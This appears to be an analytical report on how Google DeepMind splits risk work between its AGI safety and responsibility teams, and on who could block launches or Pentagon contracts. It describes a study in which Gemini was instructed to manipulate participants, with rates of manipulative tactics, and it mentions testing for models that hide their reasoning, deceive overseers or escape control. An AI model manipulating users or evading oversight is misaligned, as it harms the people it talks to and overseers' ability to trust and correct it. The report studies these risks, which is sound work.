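Engineers on the technical side build the defenses. In April 2026, Google DeepMind's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* placed this work in the Gemini Safety team, which was part of Dragan's organization in 2024. The engineers build programs that detect misuse, including attacks spread over many separate conversations, and systems that penalize repeat offenders' accounts. They also do some testing. In an earlier version of the advertisement, Google DeepMind asked for people to develop evaluations for CBRN and cyber risks.

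The AGI safety researchers have sole charge of a different risk, loss of control. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* places the Loss of Control team inside the AGI Safety and Alignment team. The Loss of Control team's main job is to prepare Google for internal use of AI systems that might pursue goals nobody gave them.

The Frontier Safety Framework covers both weapons and loss of control, but since Google removed the councils' names from it, no public rule has assigned either risk to a particular council.

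### The manipulation study

Harmful manipulation is also in the framework, but the people who test for it study human behavior. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. They define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers evidence the person can examine.

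They ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 3,590 participants in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Each experiment had the same basic steps:

1. Participants gave their initial view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the health experiments, for example, they rated which of two food supplements they preferred. The researchers had invented both supplements.
2. About a third of the participants read cards that favored one side. The others chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges, and the model had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. In half of these chats the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics. In the other half they gave it only the goal, and told it not to deceive the participant or make things up.
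3. Participants gave their view again and got a chance to act on it. They could ask to speak to an adviser, for example, or give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

The researchers used another language model to look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy chats, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. That model found at least one tactic in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not.

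More manipulation did not reliably change more minds. In the policy experiments, both versions of Gemini were better than the cards at changing beliefs, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Gemini was most effective on finance, where the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening views people already held. It was least effective on health, where people who talked to the version not told to manipulate were less likely to become surer of their view than people who read the cards.

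Akbulut and colleagues offer two explanations for the health results. Gemini's built-in safeguards may have made it less engaging on medical subjects, and the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews by other users. The results also differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, so a test on Americans is weak evidence of how Indian users will react.

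The study is stronger evidence that Gemini can change people's minds than that it does so through manipulation. Some of Gemini's advantage over the card may come from conversation itself, since a chatbot can answer questions. The study had no group that talked to a Gemini that argued openly and used only evidence, which would have separated the two effects. Akbulut and colleagues partly accept this point, calling their measure "persuasive efficacy" and saying it may include ordinary persuasion. The stakes were also low because causing real harm would have been unethical.

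Google nevertheless used these methods in a release decision. It found that Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than material without AI, but not significantly more than earlier models, and that the model stayed below the alert threshold. The framework covers only the results of manipulation, whereas Akbulut and colleagues also consider the attempt a harm because it disregards a person's right to decide. A model that constantly tried and failed to make users feel guilty would do badly on the researchers' measure of attempts but be no closer to the critical level.

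The study appears to come from the responsibility side. King announced it in March 2026 in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, and the AGI safety team credits partner teams with the framework's manipulation tests. But Akbulut and colleagues took their definition and the eight tactics from a 2024 paper led by Seliem El-Sayed, whose 20 authors included AGI safety researchers Zachary Kenton and Tom Everitt. Engineers in Gemini Safety build the defenses, as they do for weapons.

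### Emotional reliance

Users can come to depend on a chatbot without anyone intending it. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, King's team studied the psychological effects of chatbots before the transfer. By then, the laboratory's ethicists had also written about assistants that keep lonely people talking. This puts research on dependence on the responsibility side. It is unclear who, if anyone, trains Gemini to discourage dependence.

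Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no critical level for emotional reliance. Its level for manipulation comes closest, but it treats manipulation as misuse, and a companion app that makes its users lonelier may involve no malicious user. In their manipulation study, Akbulut and colleagues left mental health, companionship and romance for later work. King wrote that the laboratory was exploring how to test manipulation in conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, which is closer to emotional reliance but still concerns a model that someone has told to manipulate.

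The AGI safety team's 2025 plan treats AI companions as a structural risk and therefore leaves them out of scope. The Responsibility and Safety Council could address them under the AI Principles, but no public record shows whether it has.

### The Gemini images of February 2024

An attempt to avoid bias led Gemini to produce historically inaccurate pictures of people in February 2024. Google said that month that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about a specific historical setting.

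Google Research's responsible AI teams, Trust and Safety, and Dragan's new organization in Google DeepMind all worked on bias or pre-launch testing, so at least these three groups could have claimed the problem. Google has not disclosed which of them, if any, wrote or approved the feature's tests. Only Trust and Safety has a known role, which was that its managers looked for extra testers after the launch.

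The harm was embarrassing and offensive but not severe, so the Frontier Safety Framework would not have covered it even if it had existed at the time. The AI Principles applied because the version then in force included a rule against creating unfair bias. It is unknown whether either of the laboratory's councils looked at the feature.

The system could produce the pictures without a malicious user because of how Google had tuned it. This would probably count as misalignment under the broad definition that Shah and colleagues later adopted. But their team was not known to work on the problem, and at that time it generally avoided the safety problems of current Gemini models.

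### Concentration of power

A company or country that automated AI research long before the others might gain an economic or military lead that nobody could challenge. Google included this risk in its report on Gemini 3 Pro, writing that large differences in automation could lead to "concentration of economic power". It did not try to quantify the model's effect on this risk, because the scenarios are abstract and have no historical data.

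Structural risks therefore enter the framework only indirectly, through the critical levels for AI research, which measure how much a model speeds up or automates the work but not who benefits. The main safeguards, tight security around the model and controls on its use, could keep a criminal or a rival government from getting the same advantage. They would do little about power that Google itself gained, and strict security might even help the company keep its lead.

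The AGI safety team's plan leaves structural risks to others, and neither of the laboratory's councils has a published duty to deal with them. The AGI Futures Council discusses the related question of how to spread the benefits of AGI, but it only advises. Some of the laboratory's philosophers may study structural risks, though that research would not make anyone responsible for preventing them. Google DeepMind's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Philosophy and Human Values, DeepMind* was for someone to study AGI's possible effects on the world, including questions of ethics and alignment.

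### Which rule fits best

The table compares the side that each rule would assign with the people who are known to have tested or studied the risk.

| Risk | Time | Severity | Source | Method | Who tested or studied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Either | AGI safety | Responsibility | Neither | Mainly responsibility |
| Manipulation | Either | AGI safety | Responsibility | Responsibility | Mainly responsibility |
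| Emotional reliance | Responsibility | Responsibility | AGI safety | Responsibility | Responsibility |
| February 2024 images | Responsibility | Responsibility | AGI safety | AGI safety | Trust and Safety, after launch |
| Concentration of power | AGI safety | AGI safety | Neither | Responsibility | Unclear |

Google's own language most suggests dividing risks by severity, but that rule fails for weapons and manipulation, two of the framework's four domains. Dividing risks by time doesn't settle who handles those two, because Google tests today's models to prepare for more dangerous ones. It would also assign concentration of power to the researchers who have explicitly set it aside. Dividing risks by source correctly places the testing for weapons and manipulation, but it would assign emotional reliance to the AGI safety team. It also doesn't explain why the engineers in Gemini Safety build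 the defenses against misuse, or why misuse takes up half of the AGI safety team's plan.

Method comes closest to explaining the division, but social science can't be the dividing line, because chemists and nuclear engineers are not social scientists. Like the manipulation researchers, they have knowledge of something outside the model. Responsibility staff seem to write the tests when recognizing the harm requires understanding chemistry, nuclear physics or human behavior. AGI safety researchers write them when the tester needs to understand the model, for example to judge whether it is hiding its reasoning. Machine learning engineers build the safeguards in both cases.

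This corrected rule is an inference from a handful of cases, and the weapons evaluations that Gemini Safety's engineers develop are an exception. The rule also describes only who does the work. Concentration of power has no clear owner in the public record. Nobody is known to test for it, and the framework's safeguards hardly address it. Researchers studied emotional reliance, but it has no critical level and no known engineering team. Responsibility for the 2024 images is unclear because Google has never said who was supposed to catch the error.

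## Whether the division shaped which risks got technical work

Google DeepMind runs many experiments on AI systems that might deceive their overseers, but it has no known engineering team for emotional reliance, and concentration of power has no clear owner. The division between AGI safety and responsibility teams may explain this difference in attention. The argument runs as follows:

1. Google gave each risk to one side or the other.
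2. The two sides differed in staff, computing power and access to models.
3. Risks on the technical side therefore received more machine learning research than they would have received under a single team.

The premises alone don't show that the division shaped which risks got technical work, because a single team might have chosen the same subjects, especially under the same executives. The argument also needs evidence of what happens without a division, which could come from other companies or from Google before and after it moved a team.

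### Assignment and resources

Google's public descriptions support the premise that each risk belonged to either AGI safety or responsibility. Google DeepMind presents the Frontier Safety Framework as its procedure for severe risks and leaves "other risks" to Google's responsibility practices. The actual work followed this division for only some risks. AGI safety researchers handled loss of control, but responsibility staff wrote many of the tests for weapons and manipulation, while Gemini Safety's engineers built the defenses. The premise would be entirely wrong if internal plans showed that both sides regularly budgeted for the same risks.

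The premise about resources is harder to check. Google has not published how much computing power either side received. The responsibility side probably had more people, but the two sides differed more in skills than in size, since the responsibility side hired chemists and nuclear engineers as well as machine learning engineers.

Access to models differed most clearly before April 2024, when the responsible AI researchers worked in Google Research, outside the laboratory that built Gemini. Pichai then moved them to bring them closer to the models, which implies he thought they had been too far away. The premise that the two groups had unequal access would be wrong if responsibility researchers could train their own versions of Gemini as easily as AGI safety researchers could. Records of computing time, or of who could experiment on unreleased models, would settle this.

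A team with few engineers can still get technical help from other teams. Google (2026) describes several technical defenses against harmful content, a typical responsibility subject. Developers train the models to follow the company's content policies and add filters that catch some of what the training misses. Google would struggle to sell a chatbot that regularly abused its users, so engineers would probably have worked on this risk however the company divided its teams.

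### What the companies publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies, including Google DeepMind, and six American universities. The researchers used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then had a language model sort them into eight subjects. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half an OpenAI paper.

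The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at the universities. In a separate keyword search, Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers mentioned risks that arise once people use a product. The table gives some of the results.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
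|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Medical uses | 9 | 53 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 24 | 28 |
| Effects on behavior, such as persuasion | 6 | 16 |

The universities published a little over twice as many papers overall as the companies, so the companies neglected medicine and misinformation by comparison. But papers on behavioral effects made up only about 0.4% of each group's papers, and none dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. University researchers neglected these subjects just as much, even though they do not work under Google's division of teams.

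The behavioral count is rough because Strauss and colleagues searched for words such as "addictive", "persuasive" and "sycophancy", and would have missed a study of loneliness that used none of them. They also searched for "reward-hacking", a typical AGI safety subject in which a system finds an unintended way to score well.

Strauss and colleagues counted 969 papers from Google DeepMind with 69,453 citations, more citations than the top four universities had combined. However, they combined Google and DeepMind for the whole period, so a 2021 bias paper from Google Research and a 2021 alignment paper from DeepMind count for the same institution. Because their figures cover Google as a whole, they cannot be used to determine whether its division into teams affected which risks got technical work.

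### Who writes with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics. They labeled each paper by the keywords it contained, and 9.5% had both safety and ethics keywords. They then linked coauthors in a network of 4,564 authors, which left out anyone with only one paper in the set.

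In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same field. To test whether this was due to chance, Roytburg and Miller repeatedly shuffled the authors' field labels and measured the network again. The real network was more divided than the shuffled ones. For example, a chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

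The separation is real but less complete than it appears from the 83.1% figure, because just over half of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people connect the fields, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two fields. But that share was still 52.9% after shuffling, so most of this concentration comes from how co-authorship generally works.

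A more recent study, *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics papers, which stayed between roughly 5% and 7%. About 1% of safety papers studied people, compared with about 10% of ethics papers, while 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements.

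About two thirds of the ethics papers appeared at the same general machine learning and language conferences as the safety papers. Safety research grew quickly at those conferences and ethics research grew slowly, even though no company structure separated the two fields there. This suggests that a single team might not have spread its effort evenly either. Ethics research also did not shrink as a share of all papers, so the growth of safety research did not visibly displace it.

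Interpretability, red teaming and alignment training made up 72% of safety research, so catastrophe was not its main subject either. Silva found only 28 papers, or 1.3%, on controlling untrustworthy models, deception, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risks. A technical team can therefore have many researchers and still publish little about the catastrophic risks that justify having the team.

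Part of the separation follows from Silva's definitions, which place most research on social bias in language models under ethics. In a separate check that did not depend on those definitions, only three of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Some of the other papers showed that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, can harm speakers of African American English. If one team builds such a filter and another studies the people it affects, the builders may learn of the harm late.

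Neither Roytburg and Miller nor Silva compared employers, so their results cannot show whether Google's organization separated its researchers or only reflected an existing separation. Someone who joins Google DeepMind after a doctorate in AI ethics probably brings co-authors and methods from that field. Co-authorship also doesn't measure informal influence, such as when an ethicist persuades an engineer to change a test without writing a paper about it.

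### Tests in two Gemini reports

Google's reports on its own models give more direct evidence. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, lists the following results:

| Risk area | Published results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Three automated tests; red teaming | Similar to the previous model |
| Quality of refusals | Two automated tests | Similar to the previous model |
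| Child safety | Red teaming | Met the launch thresholds |
| CBRN weapons | Two capability levels | Alert threshold only |
| Cyberattacks | One capability level | Alert threshold only |
| Harmful manipulation | One capability level | Below the alert threshold |
| AI research and misalignment | Three capability levels | Below all three levels |

By this count, the card contains five automated tests on the responsibility side and seven judgments about severe risk. The numbers are not strictly comparable because one judgment about a capability level can combine many tests. For the weapons judgment, experts questioned the model on two scenarios, and some obtained accurate, usable information for every step. Google DeepMind still placed the model below the critical level because the average results were modest and the experts had to steer it toward some details.

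Two of the five automated tests measure whether the model refuses politely and only when it should, which matters at least as much for the product as for safety. The card gives no separate result for bias or emotional reliance, though the content tests may cover some forms of bias, such as hate speech. Red teamers also looked for problems outside the written policies.

Some products do get separate tests for bias. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* lists representation among the subjects that specialists tested independently of the developers. Imagen 4 generates images, and bias in images of people had already embarrassed Google in February 2024.

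The published tests for severe risk have changed more than the others. The others include five automated tests that appear in both Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* and the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, although Google says it keeps refining them. Between the two cards, in April 2026, Google added the tracked capability levels to its severe-risk framework.

In its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google devoted 12 pages to CBRN weapons, 7 to cyberattacks, 15 to manipulation and at least 30 to loss of control. Loss of control, which the AGI safety researchers study, got the most space, but manipulation, studied mainly by responsibility staff, got more than either CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. Page counts are a crude measure of attention, since it may take longer to argue that a model cannot escape control than to report a test score.

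These reports suggest that how much technical work a risk gets depends more on its place in the Frontier Safety Framework than on which side studies it. Manipulation got large experiments and a long assessment once it was in the framework, while emotional reliance, which responsibility researchers also study, has no critical level. The division may still have had an indirect effect through who wrote the framework. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their "small team led the Google-wide strategy" on this kind of testing. A team created to prevent extreme harm therefore had a large part in deciding which risks Google would test for most formally. Minutes showing that responsibility staff had an equal say in the first list of risks would weaken the case for this indirect effect.

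### Before and after April 2024

Google moved its responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind in April 2024, which is a partial test of whether their separation from model development had limited technical work on bias and similar harms. If it had, that work should have increased after the move.

Before the move, Google's researchers had produced model cards and helped bring Monk's skin tone scale into the company's phones and image search. DeepMind's ethicists had written about the harms of language models and assistants. The best-documented responsibility research since the move is the manipulation study. Google DeepMind (2026) calls such evaluations the foundation for its manipulation tests on models including Gemini 3 Pro. The closest counterpart for bias is the representation testing of Imagen 4.

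Responsibility research thus directly influenced model testing after the move, as Pichai had hoped. But its clearest effect was on testing for a severe risk. It is also unclear whether the move caused this, because DeepMind's own ethicists were already working on persuasion before the other teams arrived.

Counting papers would not settle the question. Strauss and colleagues found signs that many institutions published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. Fewer papers on bias could therefore mean less research or more secrecy. A better comparison would count how often the researchers who moved ran experiments on Google's newest models before and after April 2024. Google has the records but has not published them.

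### Other explanations

Competition could produce the same pattern without any division between teams. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It covers only technical research on preventing large-scale misuse and accidents, most of which would fall on the AGI safety side at Google. The largest group, 31 papers, was about better ways to train models on human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful. No paper dealt specifically with the safety of many AI systems interacting, or with controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

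Falling on the technical side was therefore not enough for a risk to attract published research. Usefulness to the product seems to have mattered too, but it does not explain everything, since the second-largest group was 19 papers on interpretability, which had less obvious commercial value.

Regulation and shared industry habits probably influenced Google's list of severe risks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, much the same risks as Google's framework. Silva notes that other developers' frameworks also converge on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The European code of practice and California's law both push companies to manage severe risks. Since companies with different histories and organizations arrived at similar lists, Google's division is unlikely to be the main reason for its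 list.

Two exceptions show that companies still had a choice. According to Silva, NVIDIA's framework covers unlawful discrimination at scale and requires an ethics committee to review it, while Cohere's covers discriminatory results in ordinary use. Google had also made a broader promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024, to disclose its models' limitations and appropriate uses along with its risk assessments, Fortune reported. Neither regulation nor industry practice prevented Google from adding a level for discrimination or dependence.

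Researchers' own interests are another likely cause. Members of the AGI Alignment branch mostly chose their own projects, and Strauss and colleagues attribute part of the industry's focus to beliefs about existential risk. Such beliefs can have a large influence where data are scarce. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of severe harm "highly uncertain" and says it relied partly on expert judgment. This explanation is partly compatible with the argument about division, because a separate team can hire people who share its priorities. A combined team might have hired a wider range of people, or its leaders might have preferred people with those same priorities.

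Publications may give a distorted picture of the research being done. Strauss and colleagues cite a report that Google DeepMind may be holding back papers for competitive reasons. Delaney and colleagues add that companies may keep safety methods secret so that attackers cannot learn to defeat them. Companies also have a legal reason to keep research on product harms internal, since evidence that a chatbot makes users dependent could help someone sue them. Publication counts could therefore underestimate both kinds of work, and outsiders cannot tell which is underestimated more.

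### Joint work across the two sides

The two sides wrote papers together, which is the strongest public evidence against a deep divide. Shah and colleagues reported that their AGI safety team worked with Google DeepMind's ethics and responsibility teams on *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. The safety researchers contributed to its discussion of value alignment, manipulation and persuasion. The teams later collaborated on a paper about persuasion and another about when users are justified in trusting an assistant.

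Akbulut and colleagues probably took their definition of manipulation from the persuasion paper. If so, researchers from both sides of the division defined the harm, responsibility researchers measured it in thousands of people, and Google used the results in a release decision.

The paper on assistants also discussed emotional reliance, including systems that keep lonely people talking, but Google has not added a critical level for this harm. One likely reason is that dependence, unlike manipulation, does not fit the framework's idea of misuse. Joint authorship evidently did not ensure that both risks got the same technical attention.

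A leader of DeepMind's technical AGI safety work has also described governance questions as coupled to technical safety. This person wrote that the teams were building close links so that they could design governance mechanisms and alignment methods together, and that the same applied to the Ethics Team. This was a statement of intent by someone with a reason to present the teams as cooperative. Outsiders could check it by applying Roytburg and Miller's method to Google DeepMind's author lists. If AGI safety and responsibility researchers co-wrote papers about as often as chance would predict, it would be much harder to argue that a real divide exists.

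### Separation as protection for research

A separate team can also protect research that has no immediate use. Delaney and colleagues identify three reasons for a company to study safety: a better reputation, compliance with regulation and more useful products. Research that offers none of these is likely to lose out when it competes with product work for engineers and computing power. They expected three neglected subjects to progress slowly without outside support:

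- **Model organisms of misalignment:** models that researchers deliberately train to behave badly so that they can test remedies on them.
- **Multi-agent safety:** preventing harm that arises when AI systems interact.
- **Safety by design:** building systems whose safety researchers can establish in advance, for instance by mathematical proof.

Delaney and colleagues' analysis helps explain why a company might want a separate team, though they do not argue for one. Shah's guess that AGI safety research would be about ten times slower if his team did only product safety work also suggests a reason for separation. Shah heads the team that benefits from the arrangement, but his estimate fits what his researchers did with their freedom. For example, they studied grokking, in which a model suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorized its training examples. A product team with a launch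 date would have had little reason to start this work. The researchers hoped that understanding grokking would make training safer, but that hope mostly failed, and they moved on to more promising work.

The need for this protection may be shrinking. By July 2026 the AGI safety team had moved closer to Gemini because it expected current models to resemble the future systems it worries about. If they do, product work and long-term research overlap more, and researchers isolated from product work miss useful evidence.

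The defense supports separating researchers from product deadlines, which does not require separating them from ethicists. Google could have put alignment and ethics researchers in one group and kept launch work away from both. Some responsibility research needs that protection just as much. A researcher studying dependence on chatbots, for example, may never finish while also testing every new model before release. On the technical side, Gemini Safety handled much of the product work, which left the AGI safety researchers free for longer projects. It is unclear whether the responsibility researchers had a similar arrangement.

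## Who could stop a launch or a contract

A team that chooses its own research may still have no say over what its company releases or sells. It would need a formal veto to be certain of stopping a launch or a contract. Without one, it has to change the minds of the people in charge. Reviewers and employees can argue, cause delays, attract bad publicity or threaten to resign, but an executive willing to accept the consequences can proceed anyway. If executives come to agree with an objection, outsiders cannot tell whether the objector had a veto.

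The public record also overrepresents failed objections, because employees tend to leak or publish them, while a project that reviewers quietly turned down may never become known.

### Projects that Google turned down

In 2020, Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other organizations, considered helping a financial firm use AI to decide whom to lend money to. Reuters reported in 2021 that a Google Cloud ethics committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project because its members feared that a system trained on past lending would repeat past discrimination. The committee then ruled out all deals involving creditworthiness until Google could solve the problem.

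According to the same report, the executives on the Advanced Technology Review Council held back new services for reading emotions from faces. After reviews, Google also withheld a general-purpose facial recognition service in 2018 and its image generator Imagen in 2022.

The lending committee had the power to refuse a deal that a customer wanted to pay for. But that power came from Google's management, and no executive is known to have fought for the deal, so the case does not show that the committee could have overruled anyone above it, only the people below it.

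The most recent known refusal concerned weapons, in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. Google entered in early 2026 and its entry was among the successful ones, but on February 11 the company told the government it was withdrawing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites internal records showing that the decision followed an ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of resources, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. A spokesperson said the company wanted to concentrate on projects where its models were most effective.

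Both reasons may have played a part. Google has not named the reviewers, but they probably came from the responsibility side, since judging projects this way was responsibility work. Google had dropped its written pledge against weapons by then, so a review could apparently help end a weapons project even without an explicit ban.

In 2018, Google decided not to renew Project Maven, the drone-footage contract, after employees protested. It also withdrew from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. The Tech Workers Coalition, an activist group, credited "sustained" pressure from workers, according to Girl Geek X's *Google drops out of Pentagon's $10 billion cloud competition*. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI Principles, and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. The missing certifications make it hard to tell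 how much the workers' objections contributed to the withdrawal.

### Two launches that went ahead

Google opened Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, to the public in March 2023. Members of the Responsible Innovation team had concluded in a risk evaluation that the chatbot was not ready because it could cause harm. Bloomberg reported a month later that the team's head, Jen Gennai, overruled them. In internal discussions, another employee had called Bard a "pathological liar", and one wrote that its scuba diving advice would probably lead to serious injury or death.

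Gennai gave Bloomberg a different account. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the evaluation, added more risks to it and passed it to senior leaders from product, research and business. Those leaders decided that a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers was appropriate.

The two accounts differ on whether Gennai weakened her reviewers' objection. The reviewers had no veto in either account, because either their own manager could overrule them or executives made the decision. Employees also told Bloomberg that most ethics reviews at Google were voluntary, with exceptions including Google Cloud's reviews of customer deals. This may be why the lending committee could refuse a project but Bard's reviewers could not.

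The second launch was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on March 25, 2025, without a model card. Google called the release experimental, as it had with Bard, and said it had tested the model beforehand. It published a short model card in mid-April, so publishing safety results was not a condition of launch. It is unclear who approved the release, and no objection from either side of the laboratory is public, so the case is not evidence that anyone tried to stop the launch and failed.

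The protest came from outside the company, in an open letter that 60 British parliamentarians signed in August 2025. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, organized the letter. The signatories accused Google of breaking the promise of openness it made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. The public had been using the model for five months by then, so the letter could affect only later releases. Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3, but there is no evidence that the letter was the reason.

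### The end of the weapons pledge

On February 4, 2025, Google deleted from its AI Principles the list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Hassabis and James Manyika, who ran Google's research and society teams, announced the change. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together.

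The decision angered many engineers, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). It is unclear whether anyone on either side objected before the announcement, or whether either of the laboratory's councils had a say.

Before the change, a reviewer could reject a weapons project by pointing to a rule, and a manager who wanted the project had to explain why the rule did not apply. Afterward, the reviewer had to show that the project's likely benefits did not substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks, and a manager could weigh the benefits and risks differently. A rule like the earlier one makes it more awkward to overrule a reviewer, though it does not give the reviewer a veto.

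Alex Turner, a safety researcher who had resigned from Google DeepMind, made a similar criticism in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). He argues that a principle has to commit a company in advance, so that the company cannot talk itself out of it later. According to Turner, Hassabis told staff in 2026 that the principles had not changed. Hassabis could point to the drone contest as evidence that Google still turned down some weapons work, but the company had given up its public promise to do so.

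### The Pentagon agreement

In April 2026 Google amended a contract with the US Department of Defense. The new terms let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar agreements. Nolan reports that Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

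The agreement also limited Google's own power to object. Turner wrote on X that Google "affirms it can't veto usage" and had promised to modify its safety filters at the government's request, as Fortune (2026) reported. He later added that the ethical restrictions used the words "should not" and were not binding. If he is right, any reviewer who wanted to prevent a particular use had to do so before Google signed.

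Google had accepted a similar restriction in 2021 with Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which it and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. The contract bars both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government bodies, according to Breese (2026) in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*.

More than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents and several senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. According to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, their main argument was that Google cannot monitor what the military does with its models on classified networks, because those networks have no connection to the outside. They argued that trust would therefore be the only protection against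 autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

Reports from the time suggest that the employees signed before the deal, not after it as Nolan writes. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes the letter's reference to "ongoing negotiations", and AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) describes the deal as only proposed. Both appeared on April 27, the day news of the agreement broke, so the letter may have reached Pichai when the decision was already made or nearly made.

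Kent Walker, the head of Global Affairs, defended the agreement to employees the next day (Miller, 2026, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). According to Turner, Hassabis argued that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. Turner replies that Google could have done this while restricting certain uses, for example by allowing missile defense but ruling out weapons that choose their targets without human control.

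Managers also reassured employees that the military would get access only through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model. With an ordinary API, the requests go to Google, which can check them. Turner guesses that the military instead runs Gemini on its own secure servers, where Google would not see the requests. Google has not published the technical arrangement.

### Whom Turner approached

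Turner had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years. His campaign began in January 2026, after federal agents killed two people in Minneapolis and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the US Department of Homeland Security. It grew into an attempt to stop the Pentagon agreement. He thought Google would hardly notice if 100 ordinary engineers resigned, but might listen to one person it could not replace. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

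| Whom he approached | What he wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Jeff Dean | Pressure on Pichai to refuse a deal without restrictions | Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic; it is unclear whether he put pressure on Pichai |
| Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud | An end to work for the immigration agencies | No reply |
| Google's lawyers | A brief from Google itself in support of Anthropic | Google did not file one |
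| Hassabis, a second time | Consideration of a 25-page proposal for military contracts | Hassabis sent him to two senior policy staff |
| The two policy staff | An evaluation of the proposal | They referred him to their subordinates and later stopped answering |
| Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, AI researchers outside Google | Public statements | Bengio declined; Russell agreed to try, but no statement appeared |

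Turner's proposal combined contract restrictions with a new review body of seven members, two of them from Google Cloud. The body could delay a deal by up to ten days and would advise the chief scientist and Pichai in private. If they overruled it, all AI employees would learn of this from a yearly report. The body would have no veto. Turner wanted to make ignoring an objection slower and more embarrassing, and he expected management to accept a body with limited power more easily.

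Turner also organized a petition to Dean, which about 250 employees signed. He wrote a memo predicting that Google would give in, though senior managers had told him the company would never accept such a deal.

Turner's campaign had some effect outside the company. He had recruited Dean and nearly half of the Google employees who signed the brief for Anthropic. *The New York Times* reported in March that some officials hesitated to rely on Google, partly because its employees had signed the brief and because they remembered that Google had dropped Project Maven. The hesitation may have delayed the agreement but did not prevent it.

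Turner is an interested witness, and he left out most private conversations, including nearly everything Dean told him over lunch. He advises readers to allow for the fact that they cannot check his descriptions. He is guessing from the contract's weak terms when he concludes that Dean never threatened to resign. But he also reports several facts that count against his general argument, such as the withdrawal from the drone contest and the hard work of one unnamed senior colleague to stop the deal.

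He does not mention the Responsibility and Safety Council or the AGI Safety Council. They may have discussed the agreement without his knowledge, but he spent months looking for someone who could stop it and evidently did not think either council was worth describing. Shane Legg, who led the AGI Safety Council, had signed the same 2018 pledge as Dean, but his view of the agreement is not public.

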